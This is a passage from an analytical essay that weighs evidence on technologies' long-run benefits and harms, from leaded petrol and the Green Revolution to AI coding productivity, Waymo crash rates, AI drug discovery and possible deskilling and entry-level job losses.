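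An analyst can use such records to correct a new forecast, but only if they cover the same kind of forecast. Raising the cost estimate by 40 percent would make sense for a railway but could make a forecast for a pollution rule less accurate. The records are also incomplete. They cover only decisions that somebody followed up, and researchers usually measure a project's benefits soon after it opens. They also omit effects that the original forecast left out, so a forecast that didn't mention groundwater could look accurate even if the wells ran dry.

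### Leaded petrol

The European Environment Agency collected more than thirty cases in its two-volume report *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) to learn why governments had responded slowly to hazards. One of the clearest is leaded petrol, which Herbert Needleman and David Gee describe in the second volume.

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that adding a small amount of a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which allowed carmakers to build more powerful and efficient engines. Sales began in 1923. The next year five workers died at a New Jersey refinery making the compound, and in 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned there that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

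A government committee then studied 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, for about seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause less obvious diseases and asked for further publicly funded research. Congress did not fund it, and for about forty years most of the research came from scientists paid by the lead and car industries.

Seven months was too short to reveal slow damage to children. But doctors already had intelligence tests and ways of measuring lead in the body, so they could have started following exposed children in the 1920s. In 1943 Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord reported that children who seemed to have recovered from lead poisoning later did badly at school. Needleman did not report until 1979 that children with more lead in their baby teeth had lower intelligence scores, even though none had seemed ill.

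The United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning. The committee's 1926 verdict was defensible as a provisional finding about adults. It did great harm because governments treated it as permanent and did not fund the research that could have overturned it.

### False alarms

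The European Environment Agency chose cases in which serious harm had occurred. Its sample therefore cannot show how often early warnings are right, even though the case of leaded petrol seems to suggest that governments should listen to them.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 new technologies cause serious late harm, and that somebody warned early about 90 of these and about 450 of the other 900. A historian who studies only the disasters will find that 90 percent came with an early warning. But when a government hears a warning, the chance of serious harm is only 17 percent, because 90 of the 540 warnings were right. That is higher than the 10 percent for technologies in general, so the warning is useful, but it is much weaker evidence than a study of disasters alone would suggest.

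In the agency's second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as needless regulation, and concluded that only four were false alarms. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still uncertain, or governments had not regulated at all. One of the four was the American response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease that Borlaug had mentioned in his Nobel lecture as an example of the danger of epidemics. The feared repeat of the 1970 outbreak did not come.

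Their count shows that critics of precaution often use poor examples. But the 88 cases are a sample of critics' complaints, so the count does not show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. Many harmless products may have disappeared after a scare without anyone writing about them, and a company that abandons a useful invention leaves few records of the good it might have done. False warnings that nobody heeded are also easy to forget.

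A government can be justified in acting on a warning that is probably wrong. If a harm would cost $100 million and has a 17 percent chance of occurring, a precaution that fully prevents it is worth taking if it costs less than $17 million. Testing wells or children's blood costs far less than banning a seed or a fuel, so even a doubtful warning can justify testing. A ban requires stronger evidence, especially if the technology feeds people.

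### When knowledge comes too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described a more general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called Collingridge's dilemma.

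Punjab fits the second half of the dilemma well, because by the time the water table had fallen far, farmers, voters and the central government all depended on the pumping. The first half fits less well, both for Punjab and for leaded petrol. Swaminathan warned about Punjab in 1968, and Henderson warned about leaded petrol when few drivers used it. In both cases somebody understood the danger while it would still have been fairly easy to avoid, but people with power did not act.

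Dependence can also end faster than the dilemma suggests. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. Leaded petrol ruins these converters, so filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol. Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

Collingridge advised preferring technologies that are easy to correct, watching for mistakes and keeping alternatives available. Some parts of the Green Revolution were much easier to correct than others. A farmer can change seed at the next sowing, but a government may need decades to withdraw a subsidy, and an emptied aquifer may take longer still to refill. Officials could therefore have spread the seeds quickly while being much more careful about free pumping. The advice has a drawback when people need the technology urgently, because keeping an alternative in use may mean smaller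 harvests.

### Can anyone know the long-run effects?

Some philosophers think more data would not solve the problem. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. The bandit could not have known this. Everyone is in the same position, because even small acts change who is born, and those people affect others in turn for as long as humanity lasts. Lenman argues that if an act is right only when its total consequences are best, people have almost no idea which acts are right.

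The usual reply is that unknown effects cancel out. Sparing the woman could lead to a tyrant, but killing her could just as easily, so only foreseeable effects should influence the decision. Lenman objects that having no idea about two possibilities is not a reason to consider them equally likely.

Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, thinks we can assume that unforeseeable effects cancel out in simple cases, where an act is as likely to prevent the rise of a future tyrant as to cause it. That assumption fails when there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions, as with the Green Revolution. If Gollin and colleagues are right, it made the developing world richer and its population smaller. Richer people may invent more and govern themselves better, but they also use more energy. A smaller population puts less pressure on nature but produces fewer inventors. These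 effects are not equally likely opposites, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

A best guess about a technology's long-run effects may not settle whether it is beneficial, because a small change in the estimated probabilities can reverse the answer. Suppose a technology brings a known benefit of 10 and also has a long-run effect that is equally likely to be +1,000 or −1,000. The expected value is +10. If the chance of the bad outcome is 51 percent instead of 50, the expected value is −10. Hardly anyone can judge such chances to within one percentage point. If we only know that the chance of the bad outcome is between 45 and 55 percent, the expected value is between −90 and +110, so we can't tell whether to expect a net benefit or a net harm.

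One answer is that most effects fade, so the near-term ones matter most. This is plausible for grain prices, and perhaps for income, if other breeders would soon have caught up. It is not plausible for extinct species or for which people exist. Lenman favours another answer, that some reasons for helping people do not depend on total consequences. A government can have good reason to feed hungry families without knowing what effects this will have over the next thousand years.

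Cluelessness about long-run effects is a strong objection to the claim that the Green Revolution was beneficial, or harmful, for all time. Researchers can still assess its benefits up to a given date, since they can estimate how many infants survived to 2000 without knowing anything about the year 3000. An early cutoff makes a claim easier to check, but it does not make later effects less important.

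## What benefits are claimed for AI, and compared with what?

Most claims about AI's benefits look only a few years or decades ahead, so judging them depends more on what would have happened without AI than on the distant future. The boldest come from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that once AI is powerful enough, medicine and biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century" (quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). He also hoped that AI would bring poor countries a second Green Revolution.

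Unlike the slogan that Borlaug saved a billion lives, the medical forecast has an explicit baseline, the progress human biologists would have made without AI. It implies that research will go 5 to 20 times as fast. But the forecast period starts only when powerful AI arrives, so unless people agree on when that happens, a disappointing decade would not refute the forecast.

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay mainly about AI's risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further off. As a sign of progress, he cited a test in which AI could do about four hours of human work with 50 percent reliability. That result is evidence of what AI can do, but it doesn't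 measure how much anyone has gained from it.

Other people say AI has already brought benefits. Employers say it makes their staff more productive, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says its cars are making roads safer. Claims about AI's benefits can be *observed*, meaning somebody counted a change; *measured against a comparison*, meaning somebody estimated the difference from what would have happened otherwise; or *forecasts*.

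| Claim | Status | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers at one company submit 109 percent more code changes | Observed | The same company a year earlier |
| AI tools raised each programmer's output there by 46 percent | Measured | Colleagues whose use of AI did not change |
| Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes | Measured | Human drivers on similar streets |
| A drug found with AI will help people with scarred lungs | Forecast | Treatment without the drug |
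| Medicine will advance 50 to 100 years in 5 to 10 | Forecast | Human biologists without AI |

### Twice as many code changes

Programmers usually submit a change to their company's software as a *pull request*, which colleagues check before adding it to the product. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

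The researchers estimated how much of this was due to AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same that month. This is the difference-in-differences method that Gollin and colleagues used for crops. The main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with heavier use.

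The remaining increase occurred among all developers at about the same time in early 2026, so the method could not attribute it to anyone's use of AI. Some of it may still be due to AI, because developers recorded as non-users may have used tools that the company did not log, and an AI reviewer checked most pull requests, whoever wrote them. He and colleagues therefore put AI's effect on the company between about 1.5 and 2.09 times.

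The lower figure is also uncertain. Two stricter methods found increases of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though both methods tend to understate a gain that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but people who are getting a lot done also use their tools more, so heavy use may not have caused the whole increase. The comparison group was also shrinking, and only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last new model in the study came out in February 2026. Gollin and colleagues' comparison of countries had the same problem.

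Developers do not seem to have increased their pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, which would be an easy way to meet a target of doubling them. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and developers produced more new features and bug fixes. But the researchers did not measure the value of the extra code, and some of the fixes may have repaired mistakes that AI had introduced.

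In April 2026 the company spent an average of $856 per developer on its main AI coding tool, up from $42 the previous July. If AI was responsible for all 23 additional pull requests a month, each cost about $37 in fees. If AI multiplied output by only 1.46, it was responsible for about 14 of them, and each cost about $61. Both figures are low compared with an engineer's pay, but they exclude the time colleagues spent checking the code.

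Code review became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to read. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, which is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weaker evidence about code that works today and will be hard to maintain in five years.

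Most companies would probably gain less than this one, which paid for unlimited use of AI and had many new projects. The gain was 44 percent in newer code but only about 12 percent in code the company began before 2022, and that smaller gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

It also matters who benefits. A study of an American technology company with about 200 workers found that AI led them to produce more instead of reducing their workload, and the researchers warned of pressure and burnout, according to Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026). At the company that He and colleagues studied, work outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent of activity. Junior and senior engineers there gained similar amounts, whereas an earlier study of a coding assistant at three companies found that less experienced developers gained more,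 MIT Sloan reports. None of these findings shows whether the developers' pay rose.

### From code to software that people use

Pull requests are an intermediate product, like fertiliser delivered to a farm. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced how much of the extra code became finished software, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the current period may have been using AI privately.

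The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: those that complete a line of code, those that write code alongside the developer, and those that carry out a whole task alone.

| What the developer produced | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
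| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

AI raised programmers' output by 1,630 percent if output is measured in lines of code, or by 30 percent if it is measured in software releases. The 30 percent figure is closer to a measure of benefit, because people can use code only as part of a working program. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that this figure excludes AI tools that work on their own, since they cannot release software by themselves.

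Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review, test and launch what AI writes. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of only 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where the elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. In a simple case where code and human effort start out equally important, doubling the code would raise finished output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code would raise it by 26 percent, which is about the most that extra code could add without more human effort.

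Demirer and colleagues' estimate for pull requests, 2.5 times, is much higher than the 1.46 times that He and colleagues found. Part of the reason may be that Demirer and colleagues' comparison developers worked a year earlier, when AI tools were worse, while the comparison group at the software company worked alongside heavy AI users. People also tend to take up a new tool when they start a busy project, which would exaggerate its effect. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to coding tools that do not use AI, and checked that adopters' output had not already been rising faster before they adopted the tools. These checks make a large bias less likely but cannot rule it out.

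They also looked at four places where people get software, including the Apple and Google app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Consumers might still have gained by finding apps that suited them better, but the share of new apps with almost no users rose, which makes this less likely. Either many of the additional apps are poor or people have not discovered them yet. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, as He and colleagues' company does, so AI may have brought benefits that these figures do not measure.

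Bottlenecks can ease, as they did for small farmers in the Green Revolution once credit became easier to get. If AI becomes able to test and review code reliably, its effect on releases could catch up with its effect on code. The 30 percent estimate therefore applies to the tools and working habits of 2022 to 2026, and later ones may do much better.

### Productivity and pay across the economy

National figures cover every kind of work, but they are even harder to connect to AI. People looking for AI's effects often use output per hour of work and the share of national income that employees receive in pay and benefits.

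Neither number is compared with an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Output per hour also changes when firms buy better machines, when demand picks up, or when low-paid workers lose their jobs and drop out of the average. These changes could easily hide AI's effect. Suppose programmers earn 3 percent of all pay and AI lets them finish 30 percent more software over four years. National output would rise by roughly 0.9 percent, or a little over 0.2 percent a year, which is smaller than the ordinary swings in productivity growth.

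The effect could also arrive late. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that companies were investing heavily in computers while productivity growth remained slow. He and colleagues cite research showing that computers raised productivity only after firms had reorganised their work and trained their staff. But that delay doesn't prove that AI will follow the same path, since some technologies that disappoint at first never improve.

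A fall in labour's share of income is just as hard to interpret. AI could cause one by doing work that firms used to pay people for, but higher profits in any industry could also cause one. Total pay can also rise while labour's share falls. If national income grows by 4 percent and labour's share falls from 50 to 49.5 percent, total pay rises by about 3 percent. As in North Arcot, workers can become better off while the gap between them and the owners widens.

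These figures exclude some benefits. If a free chatbot explains a letter from the tax office well enough that someone no longer needs an accountant, that person is better off, but measured output falls. The figures also count spending that may bring no benefit, since building a data centre raises national output immediately, whether or not the AI it runs ever helps anyone.

Asking workers how much time AI saves them avoids some of these problems. Fisher (2025), in *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?*, reports a survey that found workers saved 2.8 percent of their work time, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day, with no change yet in earnings or hours worked. AI tools have improved much since then, so the figure is mainly useful as a baseline.

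The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), in which the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent in total over ten years. He reached that figure by multiplying the share of work for which he expected firms to find AI worth using, only about 4.6 percent by value, by the expected cut in the cost of that work, about 15 percent.

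The method is reasonable, but the answer depends almost entirely on those two inputs, which Acemoglu took from studies of early tools. If AI proved worth using for 20 percent of work and cut the cost of that work by 30 percent, the same calculation would give 6 percent. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90 percent of pull requests by April 2026, so for programming at least, the old inputs are far too low. We can't tell from national productivity figures whether Acemoglu's total was also too low, because productivity was rising before these tools existed and might have kept rising without them. Acemoglu also gave little weight to faster science, from which Amodei expects the largest gains.

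### Safer than which drivers?

Waymo can make a stronger case for its benefits than most AI companies can, because crashes are easy to count and human drivers are an obvious comparison. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 0.67 crashes causing an injury per million miles, regardless of who was at fault, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 percent fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over that distance. They had 95 percent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

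These are Waymo's own calculations, but the crash reports behind them are public. To estimate the human rate, the company starts with crashes that drivers reported to the police on streets other than freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The method comes from earlier research, including a journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Waymo also raises the human rate to include the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74 percent fewer injury crashes.

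The weighting by area matters more in some cities than in others. Waymo's estimated reduction is 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles, even though its cars crash at similar rates in both. The difference comes mostly from the human drivers, whose estimated crash rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

In a separate study, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, read the official reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars up to the end of 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). They judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes overall than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash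 less often than people* (2026).

Results for single cities were less consistent. Waymo's cars had only 35 percent fewer crashes in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where they had driven little. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo cars that drove mostly in crowded central San Francisco with people driving all over the surrounding region, which probably makes Waymo look worse than it is. Their whole result is based on 64 Waymo crashes and their judgement of which crashes people would report. Still, two different methods give almost the same figure for injuries.

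Both comparisons use the average human driver, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That average is appropriate for a city estimating the effect of replacing a cross-section of its traffic with robotaxis. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober, experienced taxi driver needs a comparison with careful drivers. If careful drivers had half the average injury-crash rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64 percent lower than theirs. The advantage would disappear only for drivers whose rate was below about 18 percent of the average.

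Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than better driving. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. That is a real benefit, but empty miles also add crashes without transporting anyone. If a robotaxi drives half a mile empty for every mile it carries a passenger, it has about 1.0 injury crashes per million passenger miles. Counted this way, the reduction compared with people driving themselves falls from 82 to about 73 percent.

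The figure of 841 avoided crashes also assumes that a human would otherwise have driven every one of those miles. Some passengers might have taken a bus or stayed at home. If only half of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, people would have had about 511 injury crashes on the miles it replaced. Waymo's cars had about 182 on all their miles, so the number avoided would be about 330. What riders would otherwise have done is therefore an important gap in the evidence, and crash reports don't record it.

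The results also may not apply to other roads or other companies' cars. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars travel only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. IIHS adds that other companies don't publish how far their driverless cars travel, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. The evidence strongly supports the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers on the streets where they now operate, but it doesn't show that driverless cars in general are safer.

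### A drug in its final trials

Amodei expects the most from AI in medicine, where benefits also take the longest to prove. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Phase 3 is normally the last large test before regulators decide whether to approve a drug.

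Finding a promising molecule is an achievement, but rentosertib's benefit to patients is still a forecast, because many promising drugs fail at this stage.

A successful trial would show that rentosertib helps people, but not how much of the benefit is due to AI. Working that out requires estimating when chemists would have found an equally good drug without AI. Suppose rentosertib adds 10,000 years of healthy life for every year that doctors prescribe it, and chemists without AI would have found it three years later. Over 20 years the drug would add 200,000 healthy years, and AI would have contributed 30,000 of them by making the drug available three years sooner.

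One successful drug would also be weak evidence for a forecast of progress 5 to 20 times as fast. If a drug takes five years to find and seven to test, an instantaneous AI search would cut the total from twelve years to seven, which is only about 1.7 times as fast. Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials take so long partly because most drugs work only slightly, and that the benefits of better drugs would show up sooner. Companies could also run many more trials at once, so that more drugs arrived each year even if each still took seven years to test. To check his forecast, researchers would need to count effective new treatments over several years and compare them with the rate before AI. A count of new molecules, like a count of lines of code, would measure output without showing whether it was useful.

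### Forecasts that were too low

Many of the claimed benefits lie in the future, so the accuracy of earlier forecasts about AI matters. Acemoglu's forecast was not the only cautious one. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of prediction) gave AI about a 2 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

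This is a good reason not to dismiss Amodei's forecast merely because it sounds extreme, but a much weaker reason to believe it. AI can exceed expectations in a mathematics contest and still fall short of them in medicine, where progress depends on experiments and patients as well as intelligence.

A correct forecast of AI's capability or revenue is also not evidence of net benefit. Borlaug accurately forecast Asia's grain supply, but his forecast did not cover what was happening to the groundwater. Revenue measures only what customers paid, so it understates the benefit when people would have paid more or use AI for free, and overstates it when AI use harms others. If two rival shops each spend $1,000 a month on AI to write advertisements and end up with the same customers as before, AI companies have gained $24,000 a year in revenue and the shops have gained nothing. A scammer's subscription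 also adds to revenue, even though it leaves the scammer's victims worse off.

### The difference one laboratory makes

So far the comparison has been with a world that has no AI, or less of it. A single AI company should instead be judged against a world without that company, in which its rivals would have built something similar, perhaps a little later. Even a ten-year delay in the new crop varieties would have done far less harm than never having them. The delay for AI would probably be much shorter, because leading laboratories often release comparable models within months of one another.

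Suppose AI brings the world benefits worth 10 in its first year, 20 in its second and so on up to 100 in its tenth, and 100 every year after that. Suppose also that without one particular laboratory, the same benefits would have arrived exactly one year later.

| Total benefit up to | AI on time | AI one year late | Credit to the laboratory | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 550 | 450 | 100 | 18% |
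| Year 20 | 1,550 | 1,450 | 100 | 6% |
| Year 50 | 4,550 | 4,450 | 100 | 2% |

The laboratory's contribution remains 100 however long AI stays useful, so its share of the total keeps shrinking. A laboratory that claims credit for all 4,550 overstates its contribution by a factor of about 45. If its rivals were only three months behind, its contribution would be about 25, and smaller still if they could catch up by copying what it had learned.

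A small share of a very large benefit can still be large. If a disease kills 500,000 people a year, curing it one year earlier could save most of those lives. An engineer deciding whether to join an AI company could reasonably care about that, but a government deciding whether to allow AI at all needs to compare having AI with not having it.

A laboratory can also add value by building a better AI than its rivals would have. If its version were 5 percent more useful than theirs, and stayed that way, it would add about 228 over fifty years, more than twice the value of the one-year head start. This may be the best argument for a company that believes it is more careful or skilful than others, but the company has to show that the difference is real and that rivals would not soon have matched it.

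As with Punjab's groundwater, harms should be measured against the same alternative as benefits, so a laboratory that counts only one year's benefits should count only one year's damage. This assumes that the laboratory changes only when AI arrives. If its early release pushes rivals to shorten their safety tests, it shares responsibility for accidents that would otherwise not have happened. And if governments would have used the extra year to prepare for a danger they could not undo afterwards, the harm from arriving a year early could exceed everything in the table.

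## Which harms from AI could appear late, and what would reveal them early?

Most evidence for AI's benefits covers no more than a few years, which is too short to reveal some kinds of harm. The Green Revolution's harms appeared late for four reasons, and harms from AI could appear late for the same reasons.

| Why the harm comes late | In farming | A possible case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| People draw down a stock | Groundwater | Human skill |
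| A cohort has to age | Diabetes in men born after 1965 | People who could not get a first job |
| Dependence makes reversal costly | Free power for pumps | Institutions that no longer need people's work |
| Small costs fall where nobody measures them | Fertiliser in drinking water | Time spent checking what AI produces |

None of these AI harms is established. For skill there are experiments, but for institutions there is little more than an argument.

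### Skill that people stop practising

People can lose a skill when they stop practicing it. A hospital could keep getting good results with AI while its doctors became worse at working without it, just as Punjab's harvests stayed high while the water table fell. The loss would matter when the AI failed or someone had to check its work.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The centres used it only on certain dates, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before AI arrived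 with 648 from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of the unassisted examinations before AI arrived and in 22.4 percent after.

With AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations. AI seems to have raised detection by about 3 percentage points compared with unassisted examinations in the same months. But detection with AI was still about 3 points lower than the doctors' own rate before AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit because doctors in the comparison group had also become used to AI.

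The fall may have had other causes. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes a professor of clinical AI who thinks this heavier workload could have caused it. That would also explain why detection was low with AI. The centres that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which can happen by chance alone. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

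A larger study in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
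| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant.

The two studies are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors work alone again. But the less experienced Norwegians reached the last phase about two years after they started, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

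Both studies followed doctors who had learned to work without AI. A larger loss could come from people who never learn to. If careers last 30 years and every new doctor trains only with AI, after ten years a third of the profession will never have worked without it, even if no individual has lost any skill.

A randomised experiment at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023 provided evidence that AI can stop people learning (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some used a chatbot much like ChatGPT, some used a tutor with instructions designed to protect learning, and some had no AI.

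An earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without AI. Once they lost access to it, they did 17 percent worse than students who had never had it. The researchers think these students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have missed the harm. The tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent and largely avoided the later loss.

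The experiment covered one school and about 15 percent of the mathematics curriculum, so it can't show whether the students caught up later. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning.

To detect a loss of skill early, schools could test students without AI every year, using the same kind of test. Hospitals could work without AI on some randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did. Where AI clearly helps patients, as it seemed to with the less experienced Norwegian doctors, hospitals could instead test their staff on recorded examinations.

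In mathematics, the concern is that people will have solutions they do not understand. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in the subject, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that the real goal is understanding, for which solving problems is only a proxy. According to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Peter Scholze, a 2018 medallist, had also called human understanding the goal of mathematical research. He did so when he welcomed the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI.

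AI could harm mathematics if young mathematicians stopped spending years on hard problems and so never learned what that work teaches. An early sign would be a growing number of results that nobody can explain, or adapt to a new problem, without AI. A correct proof that nobody understands is still useful, because engineers and other mathematicians can rely on the result. Mathematicians may also learn more from studying AI's proofs than they would have discovered alone.

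### Careers that never start

A shortage of experienced workers could take even longer to appear. If no firm will hire someone at 23, that person may never become a senior engineer, but employers won't notice the loss until about 17 years later.

Young Americans are already finding fewer jobs in occupations where AI could do much of the work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026, first published in 2025) uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and divides occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three grew by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10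 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and there is no similar gap among experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. Exposed and other occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT. But the gap persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

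Some critics think a general slowdown in hiring could explain much of the gap. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Iscenko and Millet's finding that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in highly exposed occupations have fallen about equally since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. An equal fall can still hurt young people more, because more of them are looking for a first job. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that higher interest rates reduce employment overall but poorly explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

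Similar gaps in earlier recessions are another reason for caution. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses government data to compare the employment of young and older workers, in exposed industries and in others. By the end of 2025, young workers in exposed industries had fallen behind by about 16 percent on this measure. The same calculation gives about 15 percent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18 percent for the 2008–09 recession, both long before generative AI. Older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, whereas this time their employment seems to have risen slightly. The paper also cites a Danish study that found no decline in early-career jobs due to firms adopting AI.

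Several sources show young workers falling behind in exposed jobs, but nobody knows how much of this is due to AI. Even if AI caused all of it, the harm might not last, because young people may do just as well in other occupations, where employment grew. If AI can do a senior engineer's work by 2043, employers may not need the engineers they failed to train, though the people who missed that training may still be worse off. Employers would suffer most if AI could replace beginners but not the experts those beginners would have become. A single firm has little reason to prevent this, because it can hope to hire experts trained by its rivals. Punjab's farmers similarly had little reason to stop pumping groundwater, because much of the harm fell on their neighbours.

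Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, so it should show quickly whether the gap is growing. It does not show what happens to the people who were not hired. To find out before 2043, researchers could follow people who turned 22 in 2023 and compare their earnings and responsibility at 27 and 32 with what people who turned 22 in 2013 had at those ages.

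### Institutions that stop needing people

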